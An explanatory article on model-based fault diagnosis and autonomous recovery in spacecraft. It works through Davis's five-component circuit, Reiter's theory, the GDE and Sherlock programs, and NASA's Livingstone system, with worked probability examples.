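# Model-based fault diagnosis and recovery in autonomous spacecraft and machines

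## Why a distant machine must find and repair its own faults

Model-based fault diagnosis is a method for working out which part of a machine has failed. The machine carries a description of how its components connect, how each behaves when it works, and how each can break. A general-purpose program compares that description with the sensor readings and looks for failures that would explain the readings. Recovery means choosing commands that restore the lost function with the parts that still work. Researchers first worked on the method with digital circuits, and engineers later extended it to spacecraft and rovers, which can be too far away for anyone to help in time.

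A fault is a component that no longer behaves as designed. A symptom is a mismatch between expected behavior and sensor readings. For example, a pressure reading that is too low in a fuel line is a symptom, and the fault behind it may be a leak, a closed valve or a broken pressure sensor. Diagnosis means working out the fault from the symptom, and on most missions people on Earth do it.

### Delay, silence and manoeuvres that cannot wait

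Engineers on Earth learn of a distant machine's faults only after a delay. *Autonomous Decision Making for Planetary Rovers Using Diagnostic and Prognostic Information*, by Narasimhan, Balaban and colleagues, gives the time for a radio signal to reach Mars as about 20 minutes. A signal takes about 50 minutes to reach Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter for which NASA is developing concepts for robotic landers. A fault report from Europa and the reply would therefore spend about 100 minutes in transit, in addition to the time engineers take to respond. For Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, a signal takes about a day each way.

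Some faults can do their damage before engineers on Earth can respond. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, an account of practice at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), gives the example of a valve on the Saturn probe Cassini that fails to close after the spacecraft has pressurized its fuel tanks. The pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading arrived on Earth.

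Contact also has gaps. Mars rovers typically receive one set of instructions a day, and continuous monitoring of a deep-space probe would take too much antenna time and staff. Even in Earth orbit, a fault can go unnoticed during a gap. In the summer of 2026 the LINK satellite, on its way to lift a NASA observatory into a higher orbit, passed out of range of one ground station as planned. When it came into range of the next, it was tumbling on all three axes, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Rescuing a rescue mission* (2026).

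A satellite tumbling in Earth orbit stays in orbit, but a probe arriving at another planet must fire its engine against its direction of travel at the right moment and for long enough, or it flies past and continues around the Sun. Before Cassini reached Saturn, Spaceflight Now reported that it needed to brake for 96.4 minutes. Controllers had already sent their last command, and the onboard computer was to switch to a spare engine if the first shut down early.

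The European-Japanese probe BepiColombo nearly missed Mercury on 21 November 2026, when a 37-minute braking burn stopped after 28 minutes. The probe had turned its antenna away from Earth for the burn, so controllers first noticed trouble when its signal returned too early. Head Topics' *BepiColombo reaches Mercury orbit after thruster burn cut short by software glitch* reports that the probe had achieved 77 per cent of the planned change in speed, and that the team needed four hours of analysis to establish that it was in orbit. A second attempt would have been possible, but it would have used so much fuel that a useful science orbit would have been hard to reach. The probe now circles Mercury every 75 hours instead of every 58, and ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) states that the remaining manoeuvres need no additional burns.

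### Conventional fault protection

Spacecraft have never depended wholly on the ground. Nearly all of them carry fault protection, software in which preset monitors trigger preset responses. In the usual chain, as Morgan describes it, a monitor compares one measurement with a threshold that engineers fixed in advance. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the monitor may wait until the reading has stayed bad for a set number of checks in a row before it requests a response, which is a stored list of commands. This persistence count keeps a momentary glitch from setting off a response, and it can also give another monitor time to catch the fault first.

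Cassini's protection against power loss is an example of this chain. Three nuclear generators powered the spacecraft. If one shorted, the voltage would fall below its threshold and stay there for the full count. The response would then disconnect all three generators, switch off everything non-essential, restore the voltage and restart the essential hardware, including the main computer. The computer would reconnect the healthy generators and put the spacecraft into safe mode.

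Safe mode is the general response to faults that have no specific response. The spacecraft stops its current sequence of commands, turns off nonessential equipment, turns to an attitude in which it will neither overheat nor freeze, switches to an antenna that does not need careful pointing, and waits. NASA's software design principles include a JPL rule that the spacecraft must be able to wait as long as the schedule of contacts requires, typically 14 days. The same page cites as a warning the Lewis satellite, which NASA lost because its safe mode was technically flawed and its operators relied on it.

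This arrangement mostly leaves out diagnosis, as Cassini's response to a long silence from Earth shows. A timer counted down from several days and restarted whenever a command arrived. If it reached zero, the software treated the silence as the result of an onboard fault that was blocking commands. It put the spacecraft into safe mode and waited 15 hours. Then it swapped one piece of radio equipment after another for its spare, pausing five to seven hours between swaps so the ground could try to make contact. At the end of the list, it swapped the main computer and began again. The procedure would very likely have found a working combination, but it included no hypothesis about which unit had broken.

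Voyager 1, launched in 1977, can still recover from some faults on its own. In October 2026 it fell silent for about two days and then came back without help. Howell (2026), in *NASA's Voyager 1 probe bounces back from communications glitch in interstellar space*, reports that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had come on, a swap that engineers had programmed to happen automatically. More than a week later, they were still investigating the cause. A machine can often recover from a fault without identifying the cause.

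To keep responses predictable, designers assume that only one fault occurs at a time and that any further alarm during a response is a symptom of the same fault. They also leave the diagnosis and the return to normal operation to the ground, so the drawback of safe mode is that the spacecraft must wait for its operators to do both.

In September 2007 a cosmic ray tripped a power switch on Cassini 21 minutes into its first transmission of data from a flyby. Lakdawalla (2007) explained in *Cassini went into safe mode, but everything is OK* that nothing was wrong with the spacecraft, but entering safe mode disrupted the playback and cancelled every sequence still waiting on board. Engineers diagnosed the fault within an hour, with signals taking 85 minutes each way. NASA credited their training, because the team had happened to rehearse the same fault a year before. Other recoveries take longer,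 and a Mars rover that stops for a fault may stand idle for a few days while people collect data and write new instructions.

Such events are not rare. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, used a database of 240 entries into safe mode by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, or about eleven each. The lost time includes the wait for a scheduled contact to reveal the problem, the investigation, the correction and the command's travel time. Electric engines may have to thrust for weeks or months on end, so these outages can lengthen the voyage of a probe that uses them.

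Safe mode stops the running sequence and turns the spacecraft to a safe attitude, and in the middle of a braking burn either action can lose the mission. Designers therefore often disable safe mode during critical manoeuvres, or give the manoeuvre priority over it. Morgan states the JPL rule that fault responses must put completing the critical event ahead of the spacecraft's safety until the event is over. But if the engine fails during the burn, the spacecraft must restore thrust within minutes and cannot wait for instructions. Conventional software can do this when its programmers foresaw the failure and wrote a response, such as switching to Cassini's spare engine.

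### One valve and its model

The model-based approach gives the machine some of the knowledge that an engineer on the ground would use. A simple example is the valve that Williams (2010) describes in *Model-based Programming of Robotic Space Explorers*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The valve is always in one of four modes. Each mode has a constraint on flow that must hold while the valve is in that mode, and transitions to other modes.

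| Mode | Constraint | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Flow enters if and only if flow leaves | A "close" command, or a failure |
| Closed | No flow on either side | An "open" command, or a failure |
| Stuck closed | No flow on either side | None: no command moves it |
| Unknown | None | None in the model |

Commands cause the ordinary transitions. Failures happen by chance, and Williams gives each failure transition a probability of 0.01.

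Suppose the valve is closed, the tank behind it is full and under pressure, and the computer commands the valve to open. The model predicts flow, but the sensor beyond the valve reads zero. This reading contradicts the "open" mode, and "closed" doesn't fit because the command should have moved the valve out of that mode. "Stuck closed" fits. "Unknown" also fits, but it explains very little because it fits any reading. It is included so that the program doesn't have to assign an unforeseen failure to one of the familiar modes.

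A valve also needs its driver, the electronics that pass commands to it, to be switched on and working. Williams models the driver as a separate component, with one fault mode that a reset command clears. Once the driver is in the model, the missing flow could also be explained by a driver fault, and resetting the driver before trying the valve again might fix it. Nobody has to write a rule for this case, because it follows from the descriptions of the two components and the connection between them. In a system of many parts, a program finds such explanations by collecting sets of assumptions that cannot all be true.

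A conventional rule for the same symptom might be to switch to the other engine if there is no flow five seconds after the command. This rule is fast, easy to test, and correct if the fault is a stuck valve. But it is wasteful if the driver only needed a reset, and useless if the other engine has already failed. Each such case requires another rule or another condition on the old one. Six valves with four modes each have 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations of modes, not counting the drivers and sensors. Assuming that only one fault occurs at a time keeps the list of rules short enough to write.

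Williams uses NASA's loss of Mars Polar Lander in 1999 as a cautionary example. According to the leading explanation, a jolt when the legs unfolded produced a false signal in the leg sensors, and the software stored it. About 50 feet above the ground, the software began to check for touchdown, found the stored signal and shut off the engine. Williams takes this as evidence that programmers are overwhelmed by having to keep track of unlikely hidden states. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because one more line of conventional code, to clear the stored signal before the check began, would have saved the lander. But a programmer had to foresee the need for that line, and a large spacecraft needs a great many such lines.

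Engineers at JPL tested a model-based program called MONSID on a six-wheeled rover, Athena, by reversing a steering command so that one wheel turned right when it should have turned left. The wheel dragged along the ground, but the other five compensated and the rover reached its goal. Every measurement stayed within its limits, so thresholds could hardly have caught the fault. NASA reports that MONSID identified it immediately, using a model of how all six wheels should move together.

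### Detecting, isolating and recovering

The rover test included detection and isolation but no repair. Detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation identifies the faulty component, and recovery responds to the fault. *NASA Spacecraft Fault Management Workshop Results* similarly defines fault management as detecting, isolating and mitigating events that could disturb a mission. Conventional fault protection detects faults well but has a limited set of recoveries, and it often starts one with little attempt to isolate the fault. A model-based program can do all three tasks, or it can stop after isolation and send its findings to Earth.

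A wrong diagnosis can do more harm when the program also acts on it. If a program wrongly reports that a healthy valve is faulty, engineers lose some time. If it runs in a closed loop, sending commands based on its diagnosis without anyone's approval, the same mistake during a braking burn could shut down the only working engine.

Mistakes of this kind are to be expected, because a disagreement between model and machine does not show which of them is wrong. When the JPL team first compared Athena with its model, they found several discrepancies and suspected the model. Further analysis showed that the rover was at fault. Among other things, some motors turned the opposite way from their commands, and the team had to send them back to the vendor.

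A model can also omit the thing that fails. ESA traced BepiColombo's shortened burn to a timing mismatch between its guidance software and its thruster controls, and later put the chance of this happening at one in six. No valve had stuck and no thruster had broken, so a model limited to the hardware would have had no mode for the event except "unknown", which does not suggest a repair. For any machine that diagnoses and repairs itself from a model, we therefore need to ask what the reasoning achieved and what happens when the model or the conclusion is wrong.

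## A five-part circuit: deducing a fault from a model

The standard example in model-based diagnosis is a five-component arithmetic circuit that Davis introduced in *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior* (1984). Three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, feed two adders, A1 and A2. X, Y and Z are the values on the wires between the multipliers and the adders, and F and G are the circuit's two outputs.

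| Component | Rule when it works | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = 3 × 2 | 6 | – |
| M2 | Y = 2 × 3 | 6 | – |
| M3 | Z = 2 × 3 | 6 | – |
| A1 | F = X + Y | 12 | 10 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 | 12 |

F is wrong and G is right. The model contains only the five rules and the wiring, which are enough to narrow down the fault without any description of how a multiplier or an adder might break.

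### Two conflicts

The prediction that F equals 12 relies on M1, M2 and A1 all working. Since F is 10, at least one of the three is faulty. The set {M1, M2, A1} is therefore a conflict, a set of components that cannot all be working. Adding a component to a conflict gives another, less informative conflict, so programs keep only the minimal conflicts, which contain no smaller conflict.

The circuit has another minimal conflict, which is easy to overlook because it involves G, the output that looks right. Suppose M1 and A1 both work. Then X is 6, and since F is 10, Y must be 4. If M3 works, Z is 6, and a working A2 would add 4 and 6 to give 10. But G is 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is also a conflict. This deduction uses A1's equation to infer one of its inputs from its output, although a real adder only computes outputs from inputs.

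### Four minimal diagnoses

A diagnosis has to contain at least one member of every conflict. Otherwise it would leave all the components of some conflict working, which is impossible. Mathematicians call a set with this property a hitting set. M1 belongs to both conflicts, and so does A1, so either fault alone would explain the readings. M2 belongs only to {M1, M2, A1} and needs a partner from the other conflict. Pairing it with M1 or A1 would be redundant, since each of those suffices by itself. That leaves M3 and A2 as partners, and so there are four minimal diagnoses:

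- {M1}: M1 puts out 4 instead of 6.
- {A1}: A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10.
- {M2, M3}: M2 puts out 4 and M3 puts out 8, so the errors cancel at G.
- {M2, A2}: M2 puts out 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12.

Any larger set that contains one of these four is also consistent with the readings, because the model allows other components to be faulty too. Each of the five components may be working or faulty, which gives 32 combinations. The two readings exclude only five of them: no fault at all, M2 alone, M3 alone, A2 alone, and M3 together with A2. The four minimal diagnoses compactly represent the other 27.

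### Constraint suspension

Davis used a more direct method, constraint suspension, to look for single faults. In *Fundamentals of Model-Based Diagnosis*, de Kleer and Kurien describe it as a loop. For each component, the program removes that component's rule, works out the consequences of all the other rules, and checks whether the contradiction is gone. If it is, the component is a diagnosis.

Removing M1's rule lets X take any value. The other rules make Y and Z equal to 6, and F = 10 then makes X equal to 4. Nothing contradicts this, so M1 is a suspect. If M2's rule is removed instead, the F side of the circuit requires Y to be 4 and the G side requires it to be 6, so a fault in M2 alone cannot explain the outputs.

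The program doesn't use any information about how M1 could turn 3 times 2 into 4, so a cracked joint, a manufacturing defect or a failure that no engineer has seen would all lead to the same diagnosis.

The loop becomes slow when several components may have failed together. The circuit has ten pairs to test, but a system of 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. De Kleer and Kurien also object that the method is informal. It did not define what counts as a diagnosis, so there was no proof that it finds the right ones.

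### Reiter's theory

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, supplied the definition. Reiter writes each rule as a conditional: if M1 is not abnormal, then its output is the product of its inputs. A system consists of a description SD, made up of such sentences, and a finite list of components. The observations OBS are further sentences. A diagnosis is then a minimal set Δ of components for which

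SD ∪ OBS ∪ {c is not abnormal, for every component c outside Δ}

is consistent. In other words, we withdraw the assumption that a component works only where we must. Reiter calls this the principle of parsimony. Without it, "everything is broken" would be an acceptable answer to almost any symptom.

Reiter proved from this definition that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. The proof also justified Davis's procedure for single faults, which intersects the known conflicts and then tests each component in the intersection by suspending its rule.

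Reiter's algorithm finds the hitting sets by growing a tree, obtaining conflicts only as needed. On the circuit, it might run as follows.

1. A theorem prover looks for a conflict among all five components and returns {M1, M2, A1}. The tree gets one branch for each member.
2. On the M1 branch, the prover looks for a conflict that does not involve M1. There is none, so {M1} is a diagnosis. The A1 branch ends in the same way.
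3. On the M2 branch, the prover returns {M1, M3, A1, A2}, and the branch splits into four.
4. The algorithm closes the branches for M2 with M1 and M2 with A1, because each contains a diagnosis it already has. The remaining two yield {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}.

The tree grows level by level, so single faults appear before double faults, and a user who considers triple faults too unlikely can stop at the second level. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that the published algorithm can miss diagnoses under certain conditions, and they gave a corrected version with a proof.

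### The General Diagnostic Engine

*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987), published in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), a working program built on the same idea. Williams also wrote the valve model in the previous section. One part of GDE predicts values from the rules of a particular device, and the rest, which does the diagnosis, works for any device.

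Whenever GDE computes a value, it also records the smallest sets of components that must be working for the value to follow. After the readings of F and G, its records for the three inner wires are these:

| Wire | Value | Follows if these work |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | M1 |
| X | 4 | A1 and M2; or A1, A2 and M3 |
| Y | 6 | M2; or A2 and M3 |
| Y | 4 | A1 and M1 |
| Z | 6 | M3; or A2 and M2 |
| Z | 8 | A1, A2 and M1 |

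These records save the program from repeating calculations and show in advance what a new measurement would imply. If a technician measured 4 at X, the set {M1} would be a conflict by itself, so M1 would certainly be faulty. If X were 6, the two sets that support the value 4 would become conflicts.

GDE updates its diagnoses after each new conflict. It starts with the empty set, which means that every component works. After the conflict {M1, M2, A1}, it replaces the empty set with {M1}, {M2} and {A1}. {M1} and {A1} also account for the next conflict, {M1, M3, A1, A2}, but {M2} does not, so GDE extends {M2} with each member of that conflict. It then discards any extension that contains a smaller diagnosis.

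### Probabilities and the next measurement

Logic alone does not rank the four minimal diagnoses, but a technician would suspect a single fault first. GDE ranks them using a failure probability for each component. It assumes that components fail independently, so it can multiply the probabilities that each one has failed or is working. If every component has a failure probability of 0.01, the probability that only A1 has failed is 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. The probability that only M2 and A2 have failed is 0.01² × 0.99³, which is 99 times smaller.

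The program then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities after each reading. A diagnosis that predicted a different value drops to zero, one that predicted the reading keeps its full probability, and one that predicted no value keeps only a fraction of it. The program then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After F = 10 and G = 12, {M1} and {A1} each have a probability of 0.478, while {M2, M3} and {M2, A2} each have a probability of about 0.005.

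To separate the leaders, somebody has to measure another wire. GDE chooses the wire by entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty remains:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of diagnosis i. H is zero when one diagnosis is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. The best measurement is the one that leaves the lowest entropy on average. De Kleer and Williams showed that the program can compute this average without working through each outcome separately. For a wire x with m possible values v₁ to vₘ, the expected entropy after measuring it is

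H + Σ p(x = vₖ) log p(x = vₖ) + p(U) log m

where p(U) is the total probability of the diagnoses that predict no value for x. This is the formula as they corrected it in 2006. GDE leaves out H, which is the same for every wire, and adds 1. In the resulting cost, 1 means that the measurement would reveal nothing, and lower is better.

For X the arithmetic is almost simple enough to do in one's head. A fault in M1 predicts X = 4 and a fault in A1 predicts X = 6, each with a probability close to one half. Two equal outcomes contribute −0.69 to the sum, using natural logarithms, so the cost is about 0.31. The full calculation includes the rarer diagnoses and gives 0.28. Measuring Y or Z would be nearly useless, since both leading diagnoses predict 6 on each wire. De Kleer and Williams followed the costs through a whole session, with 16 possible values per wire:

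| Readings so far | F | G | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| F = 10 | – | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| and G = 12 | – | – | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| and X = 6 | – | – | – | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| and Y = 4 | – | – | – | – | 0.14 |

When X turns out to be 6, the probability of {A1} rises to 0.942. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate reaches some threshold. Their example threshold of 0.9 would end the session here, even though A1 is healthy. In the example they set up, M2 puts out 2 too little and A2 adds 2 too much, so the errors cancel at G. Only the further readings Y = 4 and Z = 6 reveal this, raising the probability of {M2, A2} from under 0.01 to 0.970.

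The program's reasoning was correct at 0.942, but its assumptions still left a chance of about 2 per cent that A1 was working, and in this case it was. De Kleer and Williams advise raising the threshold when a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. A technician at a workbench can replace A1, see that F still reads 10, and carry on, but a spacecraft in the middle of a braking burn cannot recover so easily from a wrong diagnosis.

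A new reading can also rule out every current diagnosis. In Reiter's example, Y measures 5, which none of the four minimal diagnoses predicted. M2 must then be faulty. But a Y of 5 does not explain the observed value of F or G, so M1 or A1 must also be faulty, as must M3 or A2. Four triple faults replace the four earlier diagnoses. A program that assumed a single fault, as the designers of conventional fault protection do, would have no diagnosis left.

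GDE looks only one measurement ahead, because planning a whole sequence would take too much computation. It also assumes that someone can probe any wire. A spacecraft's sensors are fixed before launch, and if none of them measures X, the reasoning stops at two diagnoses with a probability of 0.478 each. The spacecraft can then learn more only by issuing a command whose effects would differ between the two diagnoses.

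### Fault models and the unknown mode

A diagnostic program that models only how components work correctly will include absurd failures among its possible diagnoses. De Kleer and Williams give the example of a light bulb. Most model-based programs of the 1980s treated a bulb as just as likely to become permanently lit, even when disconnected, as to burn out, because both are departures from correct behavior and the programs had no other criterion for judging faults.

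Two groups changed this in 1989 by putting fault models back. Struss and Dressler (1989), in *"Physical Negation": Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine*, extended GDE to check whether any of a component's known ways of failing would explain the readings. If none would, the program could conclude that the component was working, though this conclusion could be wrong if the list of failures was incomplete. De Kleer and Williams were more cautious in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*. Their program, Sherlock, gave each component a set of modes with probabilities, as in the valve model, including a low-probability unknown mode for unforeseen failures.

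Their example is a chain of three inverters, A, B and C, each of which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The input is 0, so the final output should be 1, but it is 0. Without fault models, all three inverters are equally suspect. If A and B usually fail by sticking at 1, and C by sticking at 0, the fault is probably in B or C, because A's output should be 1 anyway and its usual failure would not explain the wrong result. The best place to measure is the wire between B and C.

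Sherlock can also combine several tests. In a second test, an input of 1 correctly gives an output of 0. After both tests, "B stuck at 1" and "C stuck at 0" each have a probability of 0.45, and the rarer failure "A stuck at 0" has a probability of 0.056. The unknown mode of each inverter has a probability of 0.014. It becomes less probable with each reading because, unlike the other diagnoses, it does not predict the reading.

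This discrimination requires more computation. With n components and k modes each, there are kⁿ combinations to consider, compared with 2ⁿ for GDE. De Kleer and Williams tested Sherlock on circuits of 400 gates with four modes each, which have 4⁴⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 241 digits. Minimal diagnoses no longer help, because a set of faults that explains the readings may no longer explain them if another component is also in a specific fault mode. Sherlock therefore searches from the most probable combination downwards, using conflicts to reject candidates, and usually stops after about five diagnoses or when it has covered 75 per cent of the probability. This means it can miss the correct diagnosis if that diagnosis is improbable enough.

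Friedrich and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy in *Physical Impossibility Instead of Fault Models* (1990). An engineer states only what cannot happen, such as a disconnected bulb being lit. They proved that, for a restricted class of logical descriptions, the time to find a first diagnosis then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With full fault models, it can grow exponentially.

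### Limits of the method

Even without fault models, the number of minimal diagnoses can grow exponentially with the number of conflicts. Ten conflicts of two components each, with no component in common, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal diagnoses. De Kleer and Williams expected such growth to be rare, because one, two or three faults usually explain a symptom. Later algorithms often compute only some of the minimal diagnoses. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) defines the task as finding a chosen number of minimal diagnoses, which may be all of them or only the smallest.

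The assumption of independent failures is harder to defend. It is why {M2, A2} began 99 times less likely than {A1}. If M2 and A2 shared a power supply, one surge could damage both, and the true ratio might be very different. De Kleer and Williams concede that the assumption is sometimes unfounded, but dropping it would require a lot of data on which components fail together. Such data would be hard to get for a one-of-a-kind spacecraft.

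The method can also diagnose faults only in components that the model lists. In a bridge fault, a splash of solder joins two wires that should be separate, and the outputs may be wrong even though every component works. If a bridge pulled X down to 4, GDE would identify M1 as faulty, but replacing M1 would change nothing. Reiter acknowledged that the theory could not cover bridge faults, because it needs a fixed list of the components that might fail. The theory also takes the measurement of 10 at F as correct, so a program can diagnose a faulty meter only if the meter is on the list.

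Davis had proposed a partial solution. The program starts with strong assumptions, such as that the wiring matches the diagram, and relaxes them one by one when no diagnosis fits. A bridge is hard to find on a circuit diagram because wires that lie side by side on the board may be far apart in the drawing. A second model, of the physical layout, shows which wires are adjacent, but somebody has to think of building it. In their survey *Model-Based Reasoning*, Davis and Hamscher (1988) concluded that researchers understood reasonably well how to reason from a model but did not yet know how to model complex devices or choose the right model for a task.

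The circuit is also static. GDE assumes that a value, once measured, stays the same, which excludes intermittent faults and any component with a memory. *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults* (Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu) later extended the method to some of these cases. The NASA tutorial *Model-Based Diagnostics* (Daigle and Roychoudhury, 2016) presents the logic of 1987 as the basis of most model-based diagnosis, but warns that in this form it ignores sensor noise and works poorly for systems that change over time. A spacecraft has noisy sensors and changes over time. Whether one of its valves should be open depends on the commands it has received and on what has broken since, so a program has to update its diagnosis from one command to the next.

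## A simulated arrival at Saturn: the Livingstone system

Brian Williams and Pandurang Nayak developed the program Livingstone at NASA's Ames Research Center. It updates its diagnosis after every command. Unlike the programs for circuits, it also chooses the commands that should restore a lost function. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes the theory and its first large test, in which a simulated spacecraft had to enter orbit around Saturn while parts of it failed.

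Early in 1995 NASA announced the New Millennium Program, a series of low-cost missions for trying out new technology. Engineers at JPL then gave a group of AI researchers five months to demonstrate software that could run a spacecraft by itself, according to *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998). For the test, the engineers defined a scaled-down version of Cassini, called Newmaap, and chose the most complex phase of Cassini's mission, the arrival at Saturn. The planet would block contact with Earth during the manoeuvre, and the software had to succeed despite any single hardware failure. Williams and Nayak's paper gives the time limit as one hour, while *An Autonomous Spacecraft Agent Prototype* (Pell, Bernard and colleagues) gives it as two. *Challenge*, a University of Washington lecture slide, lists two further difficulties: the engines would have been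 idle for several years, and the spacecraft would pass through the plane of the rings.

Livingstone was one part of the resulting software, the Remote Agent. A planner turned the mission's aims into a schedule. An executive carried out the schedule, breaking it down into configuration goals, which are conditions the spacecraft must satisfy, such as an engine producing thrust. Livingstone worked out which mode each component was in and, when a goal was no longer satisfied, looked for commands that would satisfy it again.

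### Two engines and many valves

The spacecraft has two main engines, which share a fuel tank and an oxidizer tank. Regulators lower the pressure of helium from a third tank, and the helium then pushes both liquids towards the engines. Fuel and oxidizer ignite when they meet, so an engine fires as soon as both have an open path to it. An accelerometer measures the thrust.

Latch valves and pyrotechnic valves control the paths. A latch valve can open and close many times, on commands sent through a valve driver. A pyrotechnic valve works only once, either opening or closing when fired. Engineers use pyrotechnic valves to seal off parts of the system that the spacecraft doesn't need yet or that have failed.

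At the start, only latch valves block the left engine, while two closed pyrotechnic valves also block the right engine. A pyrotechnic valve takes much more power than a latch valve and can be used only once, so the best way to produce thrust is to open the latch valves on the left. If the left engine then overheats, the best remaining choice is to fire the two pyrotechnic valves on the right and open the latch valves there. Other combinations would also work, but they would require firing more pyrotechnic valves.

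### Components as transition systems

Williams and Nayak model each component as a transition system, which has three parts:

- Π is a finite set of variables, each with a finite list of possible values.
- Σ is the set of feasible states, meaning the combinations of values that can occur together.
- T is a finite set of transitions. Each transition leads from a state to one or more possible next states.

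One example is a valve driver with three variables. Its mode is on, off, resettable or failed. Its incoming command is on, off, reset, open, close or none, and its outgoing command to the valve is open, close or none. That gives 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 combinations, but Σ excludes some of them, such as all those in which the driver is off but sends the valve a command.

One transition in T, the nominal one, covers everything the component does when nothing new goes wrong. It takes a driver from off to on after an "on" command, and from resettable back to on after a "reset" command, so a successful repair counts as nominal behavior. All other transitions are failures. A driver may also return from resettable to on without any command, which lets the model represent the intermittent faults that GDE excluded.

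The plant model, which describes the whole spacecraft, connects the components through shared variables. The driver's outgoing command is the valve's incoming command, so the valve can respond only while its driver is on. At every step each component takes exactly one transition, nominal or failure. Two components can take failure transitions in the same step, so the program isn't limited to faults that occur one at a time.

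Having all the components change state at the same time is a simplification, since a real computer sends its commands one after another. Williams and Nayak adopted it because Livingstone uses only the current state and the next one. If the components changed one at a time, a group of commands might take any number of steps to have its effect, and the program would have to search much further ahead. In the Saturn test, a single processor sent the commands one by one, and Livingstone received the sensor readings after all the commands had taken effect.

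The simplification limits the repairs that Livingstone can find. To open a valve whose driver is off, the computer must switch on the driver and then send the "open" command. Pell and colleagues left such sequences to the executive, which followed procedures that programmers had written in advance. Livingstone's successor, Titan, could plan sequences of commands itself.

### Why coarse values are enough

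Pressure and thrust vary continuously, but a variable in a transition system can have only finitely many values. Livingstone's models therefore use qualitative values, such as zero, low, nominal and high. Separate programs called monitors convert raw sensor readings into these values.

To diagnose a blocked fuel line, a program needs to know little more than that an open path produces thrust and a blocked one produces none, whatever the engine's exact thrust. If a numerical model predicts 450 newtons and a healthy engine delivers 440, the program will look for a fault that doesn't exist unless somebody has allowed for the difference. A model that predicts only "nominal" thrust is correct at either value. Williams and Nayak give this resistance to modelling errors as an advantage of qualitative values, and point to earlier successes in diagnosing digital circuits, photocopiers and spacecraft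 propulsion.

In 1992 the computer scientists Elisha Sacks and Jon Doyle had criticized qualitative equations as "far too general for practical use". Muscettola and colleagues replied from their experience of modelling Deep Space 1, the mission that was to carry Livingstone into space. They described most quantities only by how they deviated from nominal, and found this more than adequate for diagnosis and recovery. With no exact equations to establish or parameters to tune, they could develop the fault protection while other engineers were still designing the hardware. If those engineers chose a more powerful thruster valve, the same model still applied with a new meaning for "nominal thrust".

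The reply is convincing for faults that change a qualitative value. But an engine that has lost 3 per cent of its thrust may still count as nominal, and then Livingstone has no symptom to diagnose. The monitors also still use thresholds, as conventional fault protection does. If an engineer puts the boundary between "low" and "nominal" in the wrong place, the program can receive a wrong value and produce a wrong diagnosis even though its reasoning is correct.

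### Diagnosis and repair as optimisation

Livingstone's first task, mode estimation (called "mode identification" in the Livingstone papers), is to infer the likely current modes from the commands, the sensor readings and the model. Its second, mode reconfiguration, is to choose commands that will achieve the current goal. Williams and Nayak state both as problems of choosing values for variables that satisfy a constraint and maximize or minimize some quantity.

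| | Mode estimation | Mode reconfiguration |
|---|---|---|
| What the program chooses | One transition for each component | A value for each command |
| Constraint | The resulting state agrees with the sensor readings | The goal holds in the next state |
| Best solution | The most probable | The cheapest |

In mode estimation, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a transition τ of the whole plant after the observations O:

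p(τ | O) = p(O | τ) × p(τ) / p(O)

The prior probability p(τ) comes from the probabilities of the component transitions. As in GDE, p(O | τ) is 0 for a transition that contradicts the observations, 1 for one that predicts them, and between 0 and 1 for one that does neither. Williams and Nayak say that this intermediate value is hard to estimate and leave it to further research. They also assume that a transition has the same probability in every state, so in the model an engine idle for seven years is no more likely to fail than one that fired yesterday.

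Livingstone keeps only the most likely histories and extends them at each step, so it may discard the true history if that looked improbable at first. It cannot recover that history from later readings, although it may reach the same modes through a failure at a later step.

Because the current state is uncertain, mode reconfiguration must choose commands that achieve the goal from every state the program has not ruled out, provided that nothing else fails in the meantime. The commands must also be consistent with the current state. Without this condition, the program could "achieve" thrust by choosing commands that contradict its own model, since any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

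For speed, Livingstone approximates the set of possible states instead of listing them all. The approximation includes every state that can occur, but may also include some that cannot. As a result, the program may miss a usable command, but any command it chooses will achieve the goal if its model is correct.

### Two valves in series

A small example shows how the probabilities work. Two valves are in series in the only fuel line to an engine. The computer commands both to open, and each has a 0.01 probability of sticking closed. The accelerometer then indicates zero thrust. For now, we assume that the accelerometer and everything else work, and that the valves fail independently.

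| Diagnosis | Prior probability | Predicts zero thrust? | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 | No | 0 |
| Only the first stuck | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | Yes | 49.75% |
| Only the second stuck | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | Yes | 49.75% |
| Both stuck | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | Yes | 0.50% |

The three remaining priors add up to 0.0199, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. The two leading diagnoses predict the same reading, so further calculation can't distinguish them. This engine can't produce thrust under any of the three diagnoses, so the correct recovery in every case is to use the other engine.

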